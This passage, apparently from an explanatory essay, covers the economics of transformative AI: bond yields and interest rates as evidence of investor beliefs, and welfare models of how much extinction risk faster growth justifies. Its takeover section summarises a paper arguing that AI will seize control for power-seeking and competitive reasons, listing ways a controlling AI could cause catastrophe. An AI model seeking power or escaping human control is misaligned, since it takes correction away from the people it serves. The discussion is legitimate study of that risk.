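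Many economists are hard to place in the table because they worry about other harms. Acemoglu expects small gains from AI but told Fortune, "I wouldn't call myself an optimist". The surveyed economists who assumed rapid progress mentioned job losses and unrest as well as extinction, and some thought these would reduce growth.

Someone's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to what they expect for the economy. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI able to do all human work will arrive this century, and a 50% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does. Another is certain that it will arrive but puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Both have a p(doom) of 10%. The first thinks the economy will probably carry on much as before, while the second could, without contradiction, put the chance of explosive growth as high as 90%.

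If AI became able to do all human work next year, the first person's p(doom) would jump to 50%, while the second's would stay at 10%. If researchers found a reliable way to align such AI, both estimates would fall towards zero, but neither person would have much reason to expect slower growth.

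## What interest rates say about growth and extinction

Investors who buy a 30-year bond can lose a lot of money if they misjudge the future, while survey respondents lose nothing if their forecasts for 2050 are wrong. The return investors demand depends partly on how rich they expect to be when the bond pays out and whether they expect to be alive then.

The relevant interest rate is the real rate, the return above inflation. US investors can earn a real return by buying Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

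### Why both beliefs should raise rates

Saving means giving up some consumption now to have more later. People who expect to be much richer in ten years will gain little from extra money then, and people who expect to be dead will gain nothing. Both have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract lenders. A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + θg + m,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, θ is risk aversion, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and m is the yearly chance of extinction.

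Suppose ρ = 1% and θ = 1. If people expect to be 2% richer next year, an extra dollar then is worth 2% less to them, and impatience lowers its value by another 1%, so they lend only at 3% or more. Expected growth of 10% implies an interest rate of 11%. In either case, a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one percentage point to the rate, because lenders might never get to spend the repayment.

Borrowers also push interest rates up. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, investment in machines returns 40% a year after depreciation, so nobody there would lend at a much lower rate.

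A long-term rate depends on what investors think could happen over the bond's whole life and how likely they think each outcome is. The table applies the formula's logic to a 30-year bond, with growth of 2% a year unless stated otherwise.

| What investors believe | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual will happen | 3.0% |
| 10% chance that growth jumps to 10% a year after ten years | 3.3% |
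| 50% chance of the same jump | 4.7% |
| The jump is certain | 8.3% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 30 years | 3.4% |
| 50% chance of extinction within 30 years | 5.3% |

A 10% chance of either explosive growth or extinction barely changes interest rates. Even if a 30-year bond would be worthless to its owner in either case, that chance lowers its price by only 10%, which raises its yield by about 0.35 percentage points a year. Low rates can therefore show that investors don't think either outcome is likely, but not that they have ruled either out.

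### Whether rates have followed growth

In an online post in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI. Real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Their argument needs evidence that real rates respond to expected growth, which earlier studies often failed to find. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a paper based on the post, suggests that those studies measured real rates badly, usually by guessing expected inflation from past inflation. The paper instead uses inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of growth and inflation in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53.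 In the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

If θ is 0.53 instead of 1, growth of 10% implies a rate of about 6%, and growth of 30% implies about 17%. Both rates are still far above any in the recent data. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases in which a growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so applying their result to growth of 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data.

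The evidence on extinction is less direct. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, and people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has data on how saving across a whole economy changes when people expect extinction.

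Halperin repeated the conclusion about investors' beliefs in March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what 30% growth would imply. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

### Why real rates rose in 2026

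Real rates have risen since then. The ten-year TIPS yield was 1.92% on 13 April (Trading Economics, *United States 30 Year TIPS Yield*) and 2.95% in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year yield was 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury brought back that bond in 2010 (Real Investment Advice, 2026, *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields*). The record is 4.40%, from 1998–2001, a period that included the dot-com boom but no growth explosion.

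With θ = 1, the one-point rise in the ten-year yield could mean that investors expect an extra point of growth every year for a decade, or that they see a new extinction risk of 1% a year, which is about what Hubinger's estimate implies. The formula cannot distinguish between the two, and there are several other explanations that are more ordinary.

War and trade policy can also raise interest rates. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps in real yields after the US announced sweeping tariffs and after its war with Iran began. Expected central bank policy can raise rates too. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models that attribute much of the year's rise in ten-year yields to higher expected short-term rates. But investors might expect higher short-term rates because they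 expect faster growth, so this explanation doesn't rule out growth as the underlying cause.

Heavy borrowing also raises rates. Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026) attributes the rise partly to how much the US government and companies building AI need to borrow. A Reuters column in May cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach $7.6 trillion over five years. Yields respond to the supply of bonds. When the Treasury said in August that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 points, according to Enna (2026) in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*.

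Borrowing for data centres carries some information about AI, because companies borrow when they expect the investment to pay. But it reflects the companies' beliefs more than their lenders', and it would raise interest rates just as much if the data centres ended up losing money.

AI also seems an unlikely cause of the earlier rise in rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, mostly between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The changes in the three days around each of 52 pieces of news about government budgets add up to about 20% of the rise. The natural rate fell around AI releases, and Christensen and Rudebusch call its overall rise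 a puzzle.

### Bond yields around new AI models

If investors thought AI would soon bring explosive growth or extinction, signs of faster progress should raise long-term interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from six weeks before each release to six weeks after, then compared the result with the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

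Yields fell instead of rising, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then compared the releases with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict when general AI will arrive. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the forecast date moved closer, and changed little around the other 13.

In a model like the formula above, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. With θ = 2, each release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cut in the yearly chance would total 2.9 points, which is hard to believe because the ten-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. That rate could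 have included a 2.9-point premium for extreme outcomes only if something else, such as a strong desire to save for safety, was lowering the rate.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations, all of which allow AI to raise growth:

- The gains go to people who own shares, while the people who buy government bonds expect to earn less and so save more.
- The gains go to the rich, who save much of their extra income and push rates down.
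- Faster growth makes US government debt safer, so investors accept a lower return on it.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* supports the last of these by calculating that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If markets fully priced this in, yields (before inflation) would fall by about 0.7 points. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default changed little around the releases, and it should have fallen if safer debt were the main cause.

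*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. One possible explanation is that investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely.

The falls are less certain than their size suggests. They are statistically significant over three weeks either side of a release but not over six, once Andrews and Farboodi adjust for the number of bonds they tested. More than half of the releases came in 2025, when every trading day was within six weeks of one, so that year has no days away from a release to use for comparison. In Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over 26 releases, or only about 0.01 points each. But the falls after good news about AI progress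 appear separately in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and no single release accounts for them.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their study suggests that AI news affects the bond market, but it doesn't show whether investors expect a boom, a disaster or just more inequality.

### How rates could stay low before an explosion

Markets might be wrong, which would be expensive for bondholders. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about three quarters of its value if its yield rises from 3% to 8%. Anyone who foresaw such a rise could bet against the bond and make money when other investors came to expect the boom, even if it had not begun. But those investors could take many years to change their minds, and few funds can lose money for that long. In February 2026, share prices appeared to fall after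 an essay imagining mass layoffs in 2028 spread online. Halperin sees this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but it could also mean that many of them had not considered the idea before.

Growth might also not make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly produced more of what people already have, they would soon have enough. If it led to new goods, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in that case, or if people care only about how their income compares with other people's.

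The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If average consumption grew by 10% a year but bond buyers' consumption grew by only 1%, the interest rate could be 2% instead of 11%.

Fear of losing a job could lower rates even if people expected to be richer on average. Suppose workers think their income is equally likely to double or halve over ten years, which is an average rise of 25%. If that rise were certain, the ten-year rate would be 3.2% with ρ = 1% and θ = 1. With the uncertainty, it would be −1.2%, because savings would be so valuable to workers whose income halved. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, published by the large bond investor PIMCO, gives saving against such losses as one reason why AI may lower real rates even if it raises long-run growth.

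The same reasoning limits what we can learn from bonds about hostile AI. In these models, a greater chance of extinction always raises rates. But if people expected to survive an AI takeover in poverty, they would want to save more beforehand, and rates would fall. If they expected to lose their savings too, rates would rise again.

Economists disagree about which effects will dominate. Robeco's *Divergent* (2026) reports a February poll in which nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the natural rate. These objections make today's rates weak evidence against a boom whose gains go to a few people. Today's rates are stronger evidence against a boom that makes nearly everyone richer, because expecting one should have pushed rates well above 3%.

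### Why share prices are a poorer test

Share prices of companies that make AI or the chips it runs on are harder to interpret than interest rates. Expected extinction lowers share prices while expected growth may raise them, so prices might not change if investors believed in both.

Growth alone might not raise share prices either. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate, and faster growth increases both the dividends and the rate. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the share is worth 1/(r − g) times its annual dividend. With ρ = 1% and θ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% raises the interest rate from 5% to 21% and lowers the share price from 33 to 9 times the dividend. With θ = 1, the price is 100 times the dividend at any growth rate, but an extinction risk of 1% a year would halve it. Chow and colleagues reverse the condition for growth to raise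 share prices in one sentence, but their example is correct.

The profits might also not reach public shareholders. A government could take over a company that built transformative AI, competition could pass the gains on to customers, or the company might not have shares that the public can buy. Share prices are better at showing which firms investors expect to win or lose. Early in 2026, for example, shares in financial services and freight logistics companies fell sharply as investors worried that AI would take over those companies' business. Around the 30 model releases, neither the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved much more than on random dates.

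## Weighing faster growth against the risk of extinction

Interest rates can reveal what investors expect, but not whether faster growth would be worth a risk of extinction. To answer that, economists put a value on the future with AI and on the future without it. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or makes people richer. If a world without people has a value of zero, AI is worth developing when

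(1 − p) × W_AI > W_0,

where W_AI is the value of the future if AI goes well and W_0 is the value of the future without it. The largest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − W_0/W_AI. If success made the future twice as valuable, for example, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking. Much of the dispute is about how much more valuable a far richer future would be.

### Why risk aversion matters so much

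Economists usually measure the value, or utility, of a year lived at consumption c with the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ),

which becomes ū + log c when θ = 1 and ū − 1/c when θ = 2. Risk aversion, θ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value, and ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets ū using a common US estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, ū is 6 when θ = 1 and 7 when θ = 2. The table uses these values to compare an immediate, permanent rise in consumption with staying at today's level forever.

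| Consumption | Utility, θ = 1 | Risk worth taking | Utility, θ = 2 | Risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | None | 6 | None |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 12.9 | 54% | 6.999 | 14% |
| Infinite | Infinite | Anything below 100% | 7 | 14% |

With θ = 1, each tenfold increase in consumption adds the same 2.3 units of utility, without limit, so a large enough gain in consumption justifies almost any risk of extinction. With θ = 2, utility can never exceed 7 and is already 6 for people today, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth.

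Growiec and Prettner use θ = 1.5 as their main value in *The Economics of p(doom)*, because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1. The response of interest rates to growth forecasts implied a value nearer 0.5, which would favour the gamble even more strongly than θ = 1. But in these formulas θ describes both how willing people are to shift consumption between years, which interest rates measure, and how willing they are to gamble. Neither necessarily matches how a society should treat a gamble with its own survival.

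### The risks Jones's models accept

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to run it. Running it for another year is worthwhile if the extra growth exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so society switches the AI on, because 10% is more than 1% × 6. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more, and society should switch the AI off when that value reaches ten years of consumption.

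With θ = 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With θ = 2, the value of a year of life rises much faster, so society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never start in either case, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

Poorer people have more to gain. With θ = 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8%.

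In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for three possible benefits.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

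With θ = 2, even a singularity justifies at most a 7.1% risk of extinction. Infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to 7, but ordinary growth would eventually provide the same gain, and the delay reduces the gain's value by only half.

Longer lives change the result because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years. Halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable in this model, which would justify a 25% risk even if consumption didn't grow any faster. This assumes that people can get the new medicine only by taking the gamble. If ordinary research or a safer kind of AI could provide the same treatments 20 years later, the gamble would only bring them 20 years sooner. Jones doesn't model delay but notes that waiting could be best if research can make AI safer.

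### Does explosive growth require an AI takeover?

Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires people to give up control, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back production. They expect an AI takeover, driven by competition between firms and AI's own reasons to seek power, and they think it would be irreversible. They therefore compare growth of 1.75% a year under human control with growth of up to 40% under AI control.

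They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps:

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives.
- p2 is the probability that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p3 is the probability that its goals are wrong from the start, if it takes over.
- p4 is the probability that it cannot correct its goals later, if they were right at first.

Catastrophe can happen immediately or after a delay, so

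p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4.

If each probability is one half, the immediate path contributes 12.5% and the delayed path about 6%, for a total risk of 19%. If instead AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and p3 and p4 are each 10%, the total risk is 15%. But the chance of an AI-run economy that serves people well is 65% in the second case and 6% in the first. Growiec and Prettner call such figures illustrative because they know of no survey that asked experts about the four steps separately.

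They describe five ways in which an AI in control could lead to catastrophe:

- It does not care about people and uses their resources for something else.
- Its goal leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or breathable air.
- Its goal includes something that harms people, such as a new addictive drug.
- Rapid growth has side effects that build up, such as pollution or a loss of human purpose, and the AI does not correct them.
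- It stops working after people have become unable to run the economy without it.

The second is a deadly version of the incomplete goal in the content-recommendation example.

An AI designed to maximise human welfare would still need a rule for whose welfare to maximise. Maximising total welfare might lead it to create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living, while maximising average welfare might lead it to keep the population small. Many people could therefore object to the result even if the AI did what its designers intended.

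The argument for takeover is strongest as a claim about competition, but goes too far as a claim about what growth requires. In the earlier example with weak links, people kept 3% of tasks and the economy could still grow by 30% a year for a decade. People could also let AI make routine decisions without a takeover, as long as they set its goals, approved the largest projects and remained able to replace it.

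Risking extinction for faster growth is less attractive if a safer source of growth is available. Suppose supervised AI could deliver 5% growth with no risk of takeover. With θ = 2, a 1% discount rate and Jones's value of life, the extinction risk worth taking for 30% growth would fall from 4.8% to 1.9%.

### Why the tolerated risks differ so much

Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%, assuming their preferred θ of 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and conclusions both give 0.28%.) If extinction were certain to follow a takeover eventually, the gamble would be worthwhile only if people had at least 196 years before going extinct. If the risk instead rose gradually with consumption towards a ceiling, that ceiling would have to be below about 0.009% a year.

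The results depend heavily on θ. With 30% growth and a 1% discount rate, the tolerated immediate risk is 69% at θ = 1 and about 7 in a million at θ = 2. Jones's figure for θ = 2 is 4.9%, which is thousands of times higher even though it is for slower growth.

Most of that gap comes from the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero when consumption equals 1, which they interpret as a subsistence level. But their results match a starting consumption of about 47,000, apparently in dollars a year. Life would then be worth living on anything above one dollar a year. With θ = 2, this makes a year of life today worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or more than $2 billion.

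| θ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 69% | 78% |
| 1.5 | About 430 | 0.22% | 12% |
| 2 | About 47,000 | 0.0007% | 4.8% |

The last column recalculates their results with Jones's value of life. Risk aversion still matters a lot, but the tolerated risk falls by a factor of 16 between θ = 1 and θ = 2, instead of about 100,000. Setting the zero point at $1,000 a year would also raise the tolerated risk for θ = 2, to about 0.7%. The claim that a cautious society should reject almost any risk therefore depends on an implausible value of life. A limit of about 5% is easier to defend, and it is close to the median probability of catastrophe that AI researchers gave in 2023.

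Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in p(doom) and value it at zero, the same as extinction. But a catastrophe that people survive could be better or worse than extinction. If they survived with half the value of the future without AI, the 4.8% limit would rise to about 9%. If they survived in a state worse than death, the limit would fall.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

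Even if AI is coming anyway, a society can pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with θ = 1, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, their consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, though their calculation doesn't estimate how much spending would reduce the risk.

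*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. For comparison, the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

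In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP each year of the decade, even if people care nothing for future generations. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them it is zero.

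These figures appear too high. By the end of the decade, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption on Jones's assumptions, so removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.6 years of consumption. The recommended spending would cost about 1.6 years of income and remove two thirds of that half, a benefit of only 0.4 years. The units seem to be mismatched. The model measures income over ten-year periods but values life in single years of income, which makes life look ten times as valuable as intended.

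With consistent units, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk in the main case is zero. Jones's results instead apply to risks ten times as large, so a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year and a 10% risk 15.8%. Jones also tries counting one future generation, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year even on a 1% risk.

The main case may also understate how effective the first safety projects would be. It implies that spending 0.1% of a year's GDP, nearly $30 billion in the US, would remove less than 0.1% of the removable risk. If that money removed 1% of that risk, the benefit would be about six times the cost, even for selfish people facing a total risk of 1%. The case for spending more is therefore good if the risk is about 5% or if early safety research is fairly effective.

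### How faster growth could make people safer

Jones, Growiec and Prettner mostly treat a world without AI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that existing technology already carries some risk. If progress stopped, people would face that risk every year, and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.5% a year. If the stage lasts 40 years, the total risk is 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the total risk falls to 9.5%. Faster progress may raise the risk next year but still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

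This helps only if the danger eventually recedes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might with a formula for the yearly risk:

risk = constant × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

A is technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. If α = 1 and β = 2, a 100-fold improvement in technology would let people hold the risk steady by keeping only a tenth of what they could consume, and they would still consume ten times as much as before.

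A rich society would give up more consumption for safety, because extra consumption would be worth little to it and survival a great deal. The risk therefore rises at first and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. If θ is high enough, the risk falls fast enough to give people a chance of surviving indefinitely. People spend on safety in this model because utility has a ceiling, which is also why they reject Jones's gamble.

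The argument applies less well to AI than to technology in general. It assumes that all technologies speed up together, but AI capabilities could advance faster than the means of controlling them. The danger may also come from each new step rather than from time spent at a given level. If switching on a more capable AI carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner does not reduce that risk. And if haste makes each step more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but not necessarily against a pause in one dangerous field.

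Wealth also might not lead to safety spending. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that rivals, however rich, may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models both kinds of danger in an AI laboratory. In the scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Slowing down alone would add months of exposure to each model. Instead, the laboratory could put all its computing power into safety research for a while and then start its original development schedule. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's delay it could keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

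If safety research is productive enough, this plan cuts the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were much less productive, the same delay would reduce the risk only slightly. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds a smaller gain if the laboratory takes computing power from customers without slowing development. In one version, the risk falls from 75% to 51%.

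### Who decides, and whose lives count

Most of these calculations assume a single planner who weighs everyone's interests, but real developers bear only part of the loss they might cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals and compares them with a planner who counts both rivals' losses. Suppose ruin has a 10% chance of happening and would mean a loss of 100 for each rival. If there were no other costs, the planner would wait until success was worth about 22. A rival that counted only its own loss would go ahead at about 11, and fear of losing the race could make it move sooner.

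A planner who looks only at average consumption also ignores who gets the gains. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), households may want to veto AI even if its owners would gain more than households would lose. Households cannot buy shares in the private companies that would profit, so they cannot insure themselves against falling behind. Someone who expects no share of the gains would accept almost no risk of extinction.

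The models also differ in how much weight they give to people not yet born. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, includes future people but discounts their welfare. In Jones's singularity case with θ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the tolerated risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting instead raises the tolerated risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer. But if people could develop the same AI safely 50 years later, most of those generations would still benefit, so someone who gave all generations equal weight would have a strong reason to wait.

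People alive today have more reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only their interests. If they have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would extend this to 1,400, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting future years by 3% a year would lower the 97% figure to about 44%.

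Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk, because waiting may make AI safer. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone who thinks extinction is also bad because it prevents future lives would accept much less risk than his figures suggest.

People who disagree about how much weight to give future generations can still agree on some precautions. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They say democratic governments should not be guided by concern for the distant future, because this could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.
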